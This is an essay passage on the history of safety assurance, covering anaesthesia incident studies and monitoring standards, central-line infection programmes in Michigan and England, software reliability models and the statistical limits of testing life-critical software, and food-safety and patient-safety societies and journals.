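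In 1978 the engineer Jeffrey Cooper and his colleagues published a study of "critical incidents" in anaesthesia, meaning errors and equipment failures that harmed a patient or could have done so. They borrowed the technique of analysing such incidents from aviation and other fields. They interviewed 47 anaesthetists at one city teaching hospital and collected 359 preventable incidents. Human error was involved in 82% of them, and outright equipment failure accounted for only 14%. The incidents included breathing hoses coming apart, anaesthetists changing the gas flow by accident, and mistakes with syringes.

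Cooper's team also recorded the circumstances of the errors, and found that badly designed equipment, inexperience, haste, distraction and poor communication had contributed to many of them. Without that finding, the 82% could easily have become an argument for blaming anaesthetists. A hospital can change these contributing factors, which resemble the latent errors that James Reason later described.

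Earlier researchers had mainly studied deaths under anaesthesia. *Looking Back on the Anesthesia Critical Incident Studies* quotes Cooper and his colleagues as writing that nobody had focused on the process of error "regardless of final outcome". Doing so lets researchers include near misses, which are so much more common than deaths that a single hospital can supply hundreds. However, nobody knows what fraction of them the anaesthetists remembered, so Cooper's team could compare types of incident but not estimate how often any of them occurred.

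They were also wary of generalising from one hospital. Early results from a second hospital agreed on most points but differed on the effect of changing anaesthetists during an operation. At the second hospital, these handovers caused as many incidents as they revealed.

### The Harvard monitoring standards

Harvard turned this kind of knowledge into rules. Its hospitals insured themselves against malpractice claims, and their insurer wanted to know whether major anaesthesia accidents were preventable. A committee of anaesthetists, including Cooper, reviewed past claims and incidents and concluded that closer monitoring would have prevented many of them. *Standards for patient monitoring during anesthesia at Harvard Medical School* (Eichhorn, Cooper and colleagues, 1986) set out the resulting minimum standards, which were mandatory at all nine of the school's teaching hospitals.

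An anaesthetist had to stay with the patient throughout, measure blood pressure and heart rate at least every five minutes, and display the heart's electrical activity continuously. The anaesthetist also had to monitor breathing and circulation continuously, using at least one listed method for each. Every anaesthesia machine needed an oxygen analyser, and whenever a machine was ventilating the patient, an alarm had to warn of a disconnected hose.

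Insurance data from across the country showed that even such basic monitoring had been absent in many accidents, though most anaesthetists probably thought they already did all this. Doctors are not used to taking orders about their work, and the committee had expected resistance. It met very little, which Eichhorn and colleagues attributed to the evident value of preventing accidents and to having consulted the people who would have to follow the rules. It probably also helped that the rules came from anaesthetists at a time when soaring malpractice costs made outside control likely.

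In 1989 John Eichhorn compared accidents at the nine hospitals before and after the standards took effect in mid-1985. Among more than a million cases between 1976 and 1988, he found 11 major accidents due solely to anaesthesia, only one of which happened after the standards took effect. Eight of the 11 were preventable failures to ventilate the patient or supply enough oxygen, which fits the loose hoses and gas errors that Cooper had found.

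This sounds impressive, but the fall could be chance. The standards were in force for roughly a quarter of the period. If they had made no difference, each of the 11 accidents would have had about a 1 in 4 chance of falling in the later part. The probability of seeing one or none there is

0.75^11 + 11 × 0.25 × 0.75^10 ≈ 0.20

or about one in five. Researchers usually want a figure below one in twenty before they rule out chance. Even if no accident at all had followed the standards, the figure would have been 4%, only just under that threshold. With so few accidents, Eichhorn could hardly have produced a convincing result however well the standards worked. Islam and Auerbach, in *The Impact Of Intraoperative Monitoring On Patient Safety*, a review of the evidence for the US government, likewise report that his result was not statistically significant.

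They also describe a randomised trial of the pulse oximeter, a finger clip that measures oxygen in the blood and is generally considered the most useful of the monitors. The trial included 20,802 surgical patients. Doctors who had the device detected more episodes of low oxygen, but their patients died and suffered complications about as often as the others. At the Harvard accident rate of 11 in a million, one would expect only about 0.2 major anaesthesia accidents among that many patients. The trial was therefore large enough to find an effect on common complications but much too small to measure an effect on rare catastrophes. *Peri-operative pulse oximetry in low-income countries* makes the same criticism of all the randomised trials. It cites a review of them in which oximetry reduced the incidence of low oxygen by between a third and two thirds, with no significant effect on deaths.

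The national society of American anaesthetists adopted similar standards in 1986, on evidence that Islam and Auerbach call speculative, and almost all anaesthetists followed them. The decision seems reasonable to me because the mechanism is simple.

An alarm that sounds when a hose comes loose gives the anaesthetist time to reconnect it, and that benefit is clear without a trial. It is harder to tell how much monitoring contributed to the later fall in anaesthesia deaths, because drugs and training improved in the same years.

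### The Michigan intensive care project

Central-line infections are common enough to count. A central line is a narrow tube that doctors insert into a large vein, with its tip near the heart, to deliver drugs and fluids. Bacteria can enter the blood along the tube. *An Intervention to Decrease Catheter-Related Bloodstream Infections in the ICU* (Pronovost, Needham and colleagues, 2006) cites estimates of 80,000 such infections a year in American intensive care units (ICUs), with up to 28,000 deaths.

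The federal Centers for Disease Control and Prevention already recommended ways to prevent them. Peter Pronovost's team chose the five that promised the greatest effect with the fewest obstacles:

- wash your hands
- use full sterile barriers, such as gowns and drapes, while inserting the line
- clean the patient's skin with the antiseptic chlorhexidine
- avoid the vein in the groin if possible
- take out lines that the patient no longer needs

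As with canning, the science was old, and the hard part was getting people to apply it every time. Each unit appointed at least one doctor and one nurse to lead the work, and the researchers coached them in conference calls every other week. Staff put everything needed for inserting a line on one cart. They used a checklist to make sure the doctor followed the practices, and they stopped a doctor who did not, except in an emergency. The leaders received infection counts every month and rates every quarter. The researchers also wrote to the hospitals' chief executives asking them to stock chlorhexidine. At the start, 13 of the 67 hospitals included it in their central-line kits. Six weeks after the letter, 56 had it in stock.

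The researchers analysed data from 103 units, covering 375,757 catheter-days (one catheter-day is one patient with a central line for one day). The average rate fell from 7.7 infections per 1,000 catheter-days before the project to 1.4 after 16 to 18 months. Using a statistical model that adjusted for hospital size and type, the researchers estimated a 66% reduction.

The most quoted result is that the median rate fell from 2.7 to zero within three months, which means that at least half the units recorded none of these infections. But many units were too small for a zero to be good evidence that they had eliminated them. The median unit had 511 catheter-days in a quarter before the project. At the final average rate, a unit of that size would average about 0.7 infections a quarter and would have none in about half of all quarters by chance.

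The main objection to the study is that it had no control group observed over the same period. Pronovost and colleagues had considered assigning units at random, but every team wanted to take part and choose its own starting date. They therefore compared each period with the rates before the project, which 48 of the 103 units had not supplied, mostly because they had started the project immediately. The missing rates turned out not to matter much, since the estimated reduction was even larger, at 85%, in the 53 units with continuous data. The people who counted infections were also independent of the ICU staff, which made biased counts less likely.

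But nobody watched the doctors insert the lines, so the study could not show whether they followed the five practices more often. The units were also introducing other safety measures, including a sheet of daily goals for each patient and a programme to improve safety culture. The researchers had no infection rates from the Michigan units that did not take part. They argued that nobody had seen similar falls in infection rates outside the state, which is weaker evidence than a comparison with those units.

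### England repeats the project

Matching Michigan, an English programme that ran from April 2009 to March 2011, made such a comparison possible. More than 200 ICUs joined in four groups at different times, so researchers could compare units that had started with units still waiting.

In adult units the rate fell by 60%, from 3.7 infections per 1,000 catheter-days in the first group to 1.48 across all groups at the end, almost exactly the Michigan level. But this before-and-after comparison does not show that the programme caused the drop. *‘Matching Michigan’* (Bion, Richardson and colleagues) found that the decline did not speed up after staff were trained. Infections that patients had acquired before they reached intensive care, which the programme did not target, fell in parallel. *Explaining Matching Michigan* (Dixon-Woods, Leslie and colleagues, 2013) describes how units waiting to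 join improved as fast as the participants, and how each new group started with a rate close to the one the previous group had reached after its training.

The English result does not show that the five practices are useless, because the waiting units were already receiving much of the treatment. The government had promoted much the same practices to English hospitals since at least 2007, and had put them under heavy pressure to reduce infections of all kinds. The result does undermine the before-and-after comparison. If the English researchers had used the Michigan design, they could have reported a 60% reduction and credited the programme with all of it.

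Some of the Michigan reduction, though probably not all, may also have been part of a wider trend. Michigan started from a rate twice as high, and its infections fell quickly. Dixon-Woods, Leslie and colleagues cite a later trial that randomly assigned hospitals outside Michigan to the programme. Those hospitals improved faster than the general trend. They also cite a comparison of 95 Michigan hospitals with 364 others in the region. Deaths in hospital fell more in Michigan, but deaths within 30 days did not differ significantly. The programme probably worked, but the 66% figure is not a reliable measure of how well.

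### What else Michigan changed

Journalists and hospital managers often credited the checklist. Dixon-Woods, Bosk and colleagues (2011) call this a myth in *Explaining Michigan*. They warn that a hospital that copies only the checklist is like the islanders in Richard Feynman's cargo cult story, who built imitation runways and waited for planes to land.

In their view, the Michigan programme worked largely through social pressure. Units joined because others had joined, and then did not want to fall behind. Regular calls and meetings made them into a community with its own standards. Staff who had tended to accept infections came to see them as a problem they could solve together, and the monthly figures made a poor record hard to ignore. The cart made the right action easier, and the checklist gave nurses grounds to speak up. Organisers mostly relied on persuasion but could be firm with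 units that lagged.

The explanation is plausible, but it was made in hindsight. Nobody had studied the units from the inside while the project was running, so the sociologists relied on the project's documents and the recollections of its leaders, two of whom were among the paper's five authors.

In England, researchers did observe the programme as it happened, spending about 910 hours in 19 units, 17 of which were taking part, and interviewing 98 members of staff. One participating unit had transformed its care and credited the programme. Five said it had helped improvements they were already making, and 11 attributed little to it. Staff in only eight of the 17 units understood that they should use the checklist during the procedure, and staff in only two consistently did so. Many units saw the programme as one more government demand.

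These findings partly support the sociologists. English units rarely met after their training sessions, so they developed little of the community that had supposedly driven Michigan's results, and the programme added little. But most English units followed the five practices fairly well anyway, and their infections fell. A professional movement may be one good way to make staff reliable, but government pressure and years of gradual improvement seem to have worked too.

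The programme's clearest effect was on measurement. Staff in 16 of the 17 participating units said they had started collecting infection data because of it. In the unit that transformed itself, staff discovered from the data a high infection rate that nobody had suspected, and the shock led them to act. England set up a national body in 2011 to standardise such counts (*Bloodstream Infections in Critical Care Units in England*).

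### Controlling the process

Canners, anaesthetists and intensive care teams all chose to control the process and keep checking it, rather than wait for a bad outcome before looking for problems. This is useful when harm is rare. A cannery may go decades without a case of botulism, but its operators can check the cooking temperature of every batch. Likewise, an anaesthetist who may never see a fatal accident can check a patient's breathing throughout every operation.

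Such checks are only as good as the link between the process and the harm. In canning, scientists can calculate how much protection a given temperature provides. In anaesthesia, the link is obvious, but nobody has measured its strength. In intensive care, the five practices certainly matter, but a unit can follow them and still have infections. It makes sense for ICUs to count infections as well, and they can because infections are fairly common.

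Somebody also has to be able to act on a failed check. A retort operator can hold back a batch of soup, but a nurse who sees a mistake has to interrupt a doctor. In the transformed English unit, the lead consultant had senior nurses watch every insertion, including his own, and encouraged them to speak up. Elsewhere, a junior doctor told the researchers, "I've put central lines in with just a pair of gloves", because that was how one consultant wanted it done.

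## Measuring a product's safety: software reliability models and their limit

Software reliability engineers chose to measure the finished product instead of controlling how it was made. They run a program much as its users would, record when it fails, and use that record to estimate how often it will fail in future. This works well for programs that can fail occasionally without disaster. It does not work for a program that must almost never fail because, as with testing finished food, it would take an impractical number of tests to show that failures are rare enough.

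Software failures can be described with probabilities, even though a program that fails on one input will fail on it every time until somebody repairs the fault. Nobody knows which inputs users will supply next or which of those will trigger a fault, so failures arrive at irregular times. The London researchers Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini defend the use of probabilities on these grounds in a survey from 2000 (*Software Reliability and Dependability*).

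### Growth models, from Hudson to Musa

G. R. Hudson described the first software reliability model in a 1967 memo that his employer, System Development Corporation, never published openly. His model used the mathematics of births and deaths in a population. In 1971 Zygmund Jelinski and Paul Moranda, who worked on a US Navy data system, and, separately, Martin Shooman published the first openly available models. These are reliability growth models. Testers run the program until it fails, programmers repair the fault, and the testers run it again. If the gaps between failures get longer, the model projects the trend forward.

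John Musa began work on the problem in 1973, after about 15 years on an anti-missile project. He told Cusick that the state of the art at the time was "basically guessing when the software would be ready". He borrowed from the earlier models but measured execution time, the time a program spends running, instead of calendar time. Suppose testers run a program for 5 hours one week and 50 hours the next, and see 10 failures each week. The number of failures per week hasn't changed, but the number per hour of running has fallen by 90%. In *A theory of software reliability and its application*, Musa (1975) showed how to estimate the running time needed to reach a chosen reliability and convert it into calendar time, so that a manager could draw up a schedule and revise it as testing went on.

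The simplest of his models, later called the basic execution-time model, is

failure rate = initial rate × (1 − failures repaired ÷ total expected failures)

For example, a program with 100 expected failures in all might fail 10 times an hour when testing starts. After 50 repairs, it should fail 10 × (1 − 50/100) = 5 times an hour. Each repair lowers the hourly rate by 0.1, but as the rate drops, the testers wait longer for the next failure. The first 50 failures take about 7 hours of running time, and the next 40, which bring the rate down to 1 an hour, take about 16 hours. A manager who will accept one failure an hour can therefore estimate how much testing is left.

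The total in the formula is an estimate, and a small error in it matters a great deal near the end of testing. If the estimate is 100 but the true total is 101, the program will still fail about once every ten hours after 100 repairs, while the formula gives a failure rate of zero.

The formula also wrongly treats all faults as equally troublesome. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) cites data from large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. Testers tend to find frequently triggered faults first, so later repairs improve reliability less. In one command and control system, the estimated average time to the next failure rose less than fourfold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the total testing time rose nearly twelvefold.

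Other models allow for unequal faults, but none is best for every program. By the 1990s engineers could apply several models to the same failure data and check which had best predicted the later failures. The results were good enough for planning, such as deciding whether to test for two more weeks or for six. Cusick reports that in Musa's data from Bell Laboratories, the figures from testing and from real use differed by 24% on average.

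### Testing in proportion to real use

All such estimates depend on testing in proportion to real use, which Musa's operational profile is meant to ensure. To draw one up, engineers list the operations that a user or another system can start, then work out how often each occurs from system logs, earlier releases, marketing data or, if they have none of these, guesses. A typical product has between 20 and several hundred operations, and the profile takes about half an hour of staff time for each, according to *An Introduction to Software Reliability Engineering* (Williams, 2014), teaching slides based on Musa's course.

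The slides give an example with two operations, A and B. Customers use A 90% of the time and B 10%. Each operation contains 10 faults, and the team has 10 hours, enough to find and repair 10 faults. If the team splits its time equally, 5 faults remain in each operation, and the average weighted by use is 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 5 = 5. If it spends 9 hours on A and 1 on B, 1 fault remains in A and 9 in B, and the weighted average is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 9 = 1.8.

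The example is a little misleading, because on the same assumptions the team would do even better by spending all 10 hours on A, which gives 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 10 = 1. So testing in proportion to use isn't necessarily the best way to remove faults. The stronger reason to test this way is that it gives a fair sample of what customers will experience, and the failure rate means little without one.

A representative sample of operations can still contain very few of the cases that kill people. A tester working from a table of common operations might never have tried the quick correction that set off the Therac-25 overdoses in Texas. Musa's course teaches engineers to consider how critical an operation is as well as how often it is used. But if they test rare, dangerous operations more often than users perform them, they have to correct for this when they estimate the failure rate.

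### Telephone switches and the Space Shuttle

Telephone switching suited these methods well. A switch handles so many calls that data accumulate quickly, and the pattern of calls changes slowly. AT&T designed its first electronic switch to be out of service for no more than two hours in 40 years, or three minutes a year. Littlewood and Strigini's survey reports that a later model, the 4ESS, met this target in use, counting interruptions from all causes.

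The models were only partly responsible for AT&T's reliability. The company also relied on duplicated equipment and on software that detected errors and recovered from them. Its record did not rule out a rare fault shared across its switches. On 15 January 1990, a bug in the switches' recovery software disrupted the long-distance network for about nine hours.

NASA used Norman Schneidewind's model to help predict the reliability of the Space Shuttle's software. So engineers on a very demanding project found such estimates useful, though this does not show that the model made the software reliable.

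### Butler and Finelli's argument

Airliners need far more reliability than telephone switches do. The usual requirement is that the probability of a catastrophic failure be below one in a billion (10^-9) per hour. Such a strict limit is reasonable because, as Littlewood and Strigini point out, it still leaves about a 10% chance of one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. That figure is for a single critical system, and each aircraft has many.

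In 1993 two engineers at NASA's Langley Research Center examined whether anyone could show by testing that software met such a target. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, took a system allowed a 10^-9 probability of failure in a 10-hour flight. If failures arrive at a constant rate, the average time between them must be

10 ÷ −ln(1 − 10^-9) ≈ 10^10 hours

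The expected wait for a single failure is this figure divided by the number of copies on test. One copy would have to run for 1,141,550 years, and 10,000 copies for 114 years. Even then, the engineers would have only one failure on which to base an estimate. Flight computers are so expensive that makers can rarely afford to test more than ten.

The example is ten times stricter than 10^-9 failures per hour, but even at that looser rate, testing ten copies would take more than 11,000 years.

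A growth model predicts the failure rate after the last repair without waiting for another failure. Butler and Finelli tried this on data from an earlier experiment. In one program, the chance of failure per input had fallen from 0.98 after the first repair to 0.00077 after the sixth. The points lay close enough to a straight line on a logarithmic scale that Butler and Finelli extended the line to see when it would reach the target. A flight control system handles about 10 inputs a second, or 360,000 in 10 hours, so the target per input was 10^-9 ÷ 360,000, or about 2.8 × 10^-15.

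The line reached the target after 23 repairs. But programmers cannot repair a fault until it causes a failure, and the 23rd would cause one about once in 10^14 inputs. At 10 inputs a second, the testers would wait some 340,000 years for that fault alone. The same calculation for the experiment's other five programs gave between 45,000 and 680,000 years. The growth model saves time, but not nearly enough to make the testing practical. All these figures also assume that the line stays straight for eleven orders of magnitude beyond the data.

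Canners also extrapolate when they claim twelve tenfold reductions in spores, but they have two advantages. First, heat keeps killing spores even when too few survive to detect, so the treatment takes minutes. Second, spores of one species resemble each other, which gives canners a physical reason to expect each tenfold reduction to take as long as the last, whereas software faults have nothing in common that would justify the same expectation.

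Butler and Finelli allowed one exception, for systems that receive inputs rarely and whose inputs engineers can simulate quickly. Years of use then fit into a short test. With one input a day and a tenth of a second per test, the million years of testing shrink to 16 months. This doesn't shorten the testing of a flight control system, which processes inputs continuously.

### Why independently written versions do not help enough

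Engineers make reliable hardware out of less reliable parts by duplicating them, and some hoped to do the same with software. Three teams would each write a program from the same specification, and the system would act on the majority output. It would then fail only if at least two programs failed on the same input.

Suppose each version fails once in a million runs. If the versions fail independently, a given pair fails together once in 10^12 runs. There are three pairs, so the chance of a system failure is about 3 × 10^-12 per run, or about 10^-8 per hour at one run a second. Testers could verify the one-in-a-million figure for each version and calculate the system's failure rate from it.

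The result depends on the program versions failing independently. Without that assumption, Butler and Finelli could say only that the hourly figure lay between zero and about 1 in 100. John Knight and Nancy Leveson had already tested the assumption by running 27 versions of a program on a million inputs. The versions failed on 0.07% of inputs on average, but they failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Littlewood and Strigini explain that programmers who have never met can still make similar mistakes, and that some inputs are hard for everybody.

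Better-separated teams might achieve independence, but nobody could confirm it at the level required. Butler and Finelli imagined versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours. If the versions' failures were independent, the system's failure probability would be about 3 × 10^-10 per hour. If they instead failed together at a rate of 10^-7 per hour, the system would fail more than 300 times as often, yet engineers could test it for 100 years and probably never see a joint failure.

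Separate versions may still be worth building. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022) cites Les Hatton's estimate, based on the same experiment, that three voting versions were on average between five and nine times as reliable as one. That is far below the factor of several hundred thousand expected if the versions failed independently, in the example of one failure in a million runs.

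### Littlewood and Strigini's Bayesian argument

Butler and Finelli calculated how long a failure would take to appear. In the same year, Littlewood and Strigini worked out what an observer should believe after seeing none. They used Bayesian statistics, which treats a probability as a degree of belief and revises it as evidence comes in. If the observer starts out regarding every failure rate as equally plausible, and the program then runs for t₀ hours without failing, the chance that it will run for another t hours is

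t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the program has an even chance of lasting another 1,000 hours. Its chance of lasting another 10,000 hours is 1 in 11, and its chance of lasting another million is about 1 in 1,000. An observer would have to watch the program run for a billion hours without a failure before it had an even chance of lasting another billion.

They admitted that the starting assumption is harsh, because it gives no credit for careful programming. So they also worked backwards from an observer who sees the program run for 1,000 hours without failure and concludes that it has an even chance of lasting a million. For the starting beliefs they tried, the observer must have put that chance at 46% or more before the test, so the test raised it by at most four percentage points.

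They applied similar reasoning to development methods. If a method has produced a sufficiently reliable program in all n of its past uses, and the observer began with no opinion of it, the chance that it succeeds next time is (n + 1) ÷ (n + 2). Ten successes out of ten give 11/12, so the next program has a 1 in 12 chance of falling short. Even this is generous, because companies seldom know whether their earlier programs were that reliable. Combining a good method with a long test helps, but they thought it could not close a gap of several orders of magnitude.

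### Where the statistics are sound

This limit does not undermine the models when the required reliability is modest. The formula for sampling food packages also gives the number of tests a program needs. For 99% confidence that the chance of failure is below p, the program must pass n tests without a failure, where (1 − p)^n = 0.01, so n is about 4.6 ÷ p. For p = 1 in 1,000, n is about 4,600. Software has an advantage over food here because testing does not use up the product and every copy is the same.

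The best example is the Sizewell B nuclear power station in England, where a protection system has to shut the reactor down in an emergency. The system as a whole needed a failure probability of 10^-7 each time it was called on, according to *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2011). But the designers had installed other protection, including a hard-wired backup, so the main software needed only 10^-3. *Letter to the Editor* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2022) reports that engineers eventually demonstrated that figure with high confidence by statistical testing.

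Littlewood later worked with John Rushby on a way to calculate the benefit of such a backup. *Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture* describes a complex main program paired with a second program so simple that it may contain no faults. Whether the second program is perfect does not depend on the input, so engineers can multiply the chance that the first fails by the chance that the second is imperfect. With 10^-3 for each, plus 10^-5 for a mistake that affects both, the result is about 1.1 × 10^-5. The method requires a safe state to fall back on, which a reactor has in shutdown but an airliner in flight does not.

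The limits also change with technology. By 2011, cheaper computers had made much longer simulated tests possible than in 1993, and Littlewood and Strigini denied ever having set a fixed numerical limit. But they warned that with very long tests, the doubt shifts to whether the testing equipment simulates real use faithfully and recognises every failure.

### The dispute over service history

If nobody can test software for long enough in advance, its past use by customers might provide the evidence instead. Manufacturers have pressed regulators to accept existing software in critical systems on the basis of its service record. IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems, has a provision for such "proven in use" claims.

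The conditions are severe. Showing with 99% confidence that software has less than one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours takes about 460,000 hours of use without a dangerous failure, and that is for the weakest level in the standard for systems in continuous use. Throughout that time, customers must have run the same version in the same way as the new customer will, and somebody must have noticed every failure. An update restarts the count. A small change in use effectively restarts it too, because a slightly different input can send a program down a completely different path.

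Daniels and Tudor think this approach is unsound. They object to modelling software as a Bernoulli process, a series of independent trials with the same chance of failure each time, because what a program has already done can affect what it does next, and its surroundings change. If a program mishandles 29 February and starts work on 1 March 2016, it will run perfectly for 35,040 hours and then fail. They also doubt that running a million copies for an hour each tells us much about running one copy for a million hours.

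Littlewood and Strigini replied that the leap-year case is a textbook sampling mistake, because the tester should have sampled from all the dates on which the program would run. They added that statisticians have more general models for programs with memory. Ladkin (2022), in *Evaluating Software Execution as a Bernoulli Process*, also replied that the examples do not meet the conditions for using the model.

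They are right about the mathematics, but Daniels and Tudor have the stronger practical argument about service history. A company that relies on past use cannot choose its sample, which is whatever its customers happened to do, and it may not know which differences matter. A tester who simulates operation can at least vary the date.

Daniels and Tudor are less convincing about what should replace the statistics. They recommend following aviation's development standard, with more use of mathematical proof (Tudor's company sells a tool for such proofs). They point out that in nearly 30 years, software built to the standard has not caused the loss of an airliner in passenger service by failing to meet its requirements. Littlewood and Strigini replied that this is itself a loose statistical argument. The argument also leaves out the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes. Daniels and Tudor themselves say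 that the software in those crashes did what its requirements specified, but the requirements were unsafe.

The record is impressive, but for a single type of aircraft it cannot prove a failure rate of 10^-9 per hour either. The fleet of 1,000 aircraft would fly roughly 100 million hours in 30 years. If its software never failed in that time, the operators could claim with 99% confidence that the failure rate was below about 5 × 10^-8 per hour, which is still nearly 50 times too high. They could make this claim only when the fleet was ready for retirement.

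### A useful measure and a sufficient one

Applying the rule of 4.6 ÷ p to real requirements shows how quickly testing becomes impossible.

| Software | Required failure probability | Testing without failure for 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Main protection system, Sizewell B | 10^-3 per demand | 4,600 demands |
| Weakest level for continuous use, IEC 61508 | 10^-5 per hour | 460,000 hours, or 53 years for one copy |
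| Airliner, catastrophic failures | 10^-9 per hour | 4.6 billion hours, or 525,000 years |
| Safety processor for urban trains | 10^-12 per hour | 4.6 trillion hours, or 525 million years |

The growth models are useful to someone managing a software project because they show whether the program is improving and when to stop testing. But a regulator has to decide, before an aircraft carries passengers, whether its software is safe enough. A method that can demonstrate a failure rate of 10^-4 but not 10^-9 may be no help with that decision, however accurate it is within its range.

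Regulators then have to lower the requirement or accept some other kind of evidence. British officials certified the Airbus A320, an early airliner that depended on software for flight control, although *Design for Validation* quotes their head of avionics conceding that they could not fully verify it. Aviation authorities did not accept reliability models as evidence and relied on process assurance, which means accepting software because its makers followed prescribed steps. The guidelines for Britain's nuclear industry set a limit based on what engineers could show. Nobody could assume a failure probability lower than 10^-4 per demand for safety-critical software, so designers had to use separate equipment if a plant needed more protection.

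## Founding journals, societies and research posts

A method spreads only if people who have never met its inventors trust it and apply it in the same way. Societies help by testing methods and publishing the ones they approve. Journals help by having reviewers decide which results are good enough to print. Universities hire and promote people partly on what they have published, so a journal also makes it easier to build a career on a subject. Food safety, patient safety and software reliability all acquired some of these institutions, but in different orders and with very different results.

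### How a test method became official

American chemists formed the oldest of these societies, the Association of Official Agricultural Chemists (now AOAC International), in 1884 to agree on standard methods for analysing fertiliser, according to Iowa State University's *AOAC International Records*. A government chemist had a poor case against a dealer accused of selling weak fertiliser if another competent chemist could test the same bag and get a different result.

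The association's solution was the collaborative study, which its officer Albert Pohland describes in *Validated Analytical Methods* (2002). Several laboratories analyse the same material with the proposed method, and a board compares their results. If competent analysts get equivalent answers, the board declares the method official.

The study also measures how much laboratories' results for the same sample are likely to differ, which matters when a result is close to a legal limit. Suppose the limit for a contaminant is 10 parts per million and results have a standard deviation of 1. Food exactly at the limit will give a reading above 11 about 16% of the time, but above 12 only about 2% of the time. An inspector who knows this can wait for a reading above 12 before prosecuting.

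AOAC's methods carried authority largely because the chemists who approved them also enforced the law. Until 1987, only government analysts could be full voting members. Harvey Wiley, one of AOAC's founders, ran the government's Bureau of Chemistry. In Food Safety News' *Scientists seek to build global confidence in analytical solutions for food safety* (2018), AOAC credits him with writing the 1906 food and drug law. The association became independent of the government only in 1979. It published its first collected methods in 1920, and the 2000 edition contained more than 2,000 methods.

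In 1972 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) adopted a policy of using the latest AOAC edition in its enforcement work, unless a regulation prescribed another method. But from 1982 federal drafting rules allowed regulations to adopt only a specific edition of an outside publication. The FDA's policy therefore referred to the 1980 edition for more than forty years (Federal Register, 2026). The Canadian Food Inspection Agency has avoided this problem for nutrients by using methods from the most recent edition wherever possible.

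The FDA revoked the policy in March 2026. Some commenters had feared that this would discredit methods used around the world or put the United States at a disadvantage in trade disputes. The agency replied that the policy had applied only to its own laboratories, which could still use AOAC methods where they were suitable. It estimated that the change would cost nothing because its practice would stay the same. The agency had some interest in playing the change down, but if it was right, the clause had become a formality and chemists were using the methods because they trusted them. The FDA now puts more weight on whether a laboratory has validated its methods to international standards, whoever devised them.

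A few old clauses remain, including one on caustic poisons. In June 2026, eCFR's *§ 1230.34 Analysis* still prescribed the methods of the "Association of Official Agricultural Chemists", a name the association dropped in 1965. The rule also lets analysts use any other method that satisfies the FDA.

### The milk inspectors' two journals

The milk inspectors who met in Milwaukee in 1911 had legal powers but often little respect. The International Association for Food Protection's *History 1911-2011* (2011) explains that some inspectors owed their posts to party loyalty, and that farmers often refused to listen to men who knew less about dairying than they did. In some areas, veterinarians were trying to take over the work. The association the inspectors founded admitted only people with experience of dairy or milk inspection, and tried to make inspection uniform and better informed. In 1923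 it defined the conditions for proper pasteurisation and endorsed it as the only adequate safeguard for milk supplies.

The journal took much longer. Members first discussed one in 1931, and the first issue came out six years later. By 1946 it had a circulation of more than 3,000 across 17 countries, but the association remained a small operation. Until 1973 its office was a remodelled poultry house on its executive secretary's farm in Indiana.

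Researchers wanted the journal to publish their experiments, while many working inspectors wanted practical advice. In the mid-1960s the association hired a part-time editor to add "how-to" articles. In 1968 it began charging researchers for each page they published, which paid for extra pages and faster publication and gave the association a financial reason to print more research. By 1978, a year after the journal became the *Journal of Food Protection*, leading European scientists were sending it papers, but the journal still lacked articles of general interest.

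The association launched a separate journal for practitioners, *Dairy and Food Sanitation*, in January 1981. This was a risk, because the association had lost about $30,000 the year before. The journal needed about 3,000 subscribers to cover its costs. In 1982 it had little more than 2,000, and the board considered whether to continue it. The journal survived, and its successor today is *Food Protection Trends*.

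Having two journals was probably the right choice. Research reviewers look for something new, but an inspector may need a clear account of something researchers have known for decades. A young field may be able to support only one journal, though, and researchers are likely to fill it because they have more reason to write than inspectors do.

The association also reached practitioners with a manual on investigating outbreaks. By 1975 it had sold about 90,000 copies of the first two editions, or nearly 40 for each of the 2,300 members it had in 1978. A health officer investigating an outbreak could follow the manual without belonging to the association or reading either journal.

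Employees of regulated companies gradually came to outnumber government employees in both food societies. Government employees once made up 80 to 90% of AOAC's members, but by 2002 they made up about 20%, and industry employees 65%. In the inspectors' association, 53% of members came from industry by 1984 and 30% from government. This presumably helped the methods spread inside companies, but it also gave regulated firms a large say in the societies that set the standards.

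### Two patient safety foundations

Foundations did much of the early work in patient safety that societies had done in food safety. In 1985 the anaesthetist Ellison Pierce and Jeffrey Cooper, the engineer who had studied near misses, set up the Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation. It funded research and published a newsletter for practising anaesthetists.

Martin Hatlie, a lawyer at the American Medical Association (AMA), wanted a similar foundation for the whole of medicine. Several AMA trustees announced one at the 1996 Annenberg conference, before their board had approved it. The board took seven months and six meetings to agree, then promised $1 million over three years, and the National Patient Safety Foundation opened in 1997. Its 40 directors included insurers, manufacturers and consumer advocates as well as doctors. Cooper chaired its research committee, and its grants helped a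 group of young researchers specialise in the new field. By 2001 the foundation had a library of more than 2,500 articles, papers and books.

The AMA also supplied the foundation's offices and staff, which gave it considerable control. When the foundation broke away in 2004, the AMA withdrew all its funding, including a research fund that was supposed to be permanent. The foundation never found a secure replacement and merged with a larger charity, the Institute for Healthcare Improvement, in 2017. By then the field also had research money from the federal Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, so it did not depend on one foundation.

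Specialist journals on patient safety came late. *BMJ Quality & Safety* began in 1992 as *Quality in Health Care* and added "safety" to its title only in 2002. The *Journal of Patient Safety*, sponsored by the foundation, followed in 2005. The foundation ended its sponsorship in 2011, after the journal appointed an editor without consulting it.

### More than a hundred software reliability models

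Software reliability engineers organised inside larger engineering bodies, and from 1990 they had an annual symposium under IEEE, an international association of engineers. Norman Schneidewind and Martin Shooman were professors at engineering schools, but John Musa told Cusick that his work on reliability was a sideline for some years. Musa remembered that researchers and practitioners mixed unusually freely at the symposium, which included a panel called "Anything You Want to Ask About SRE".

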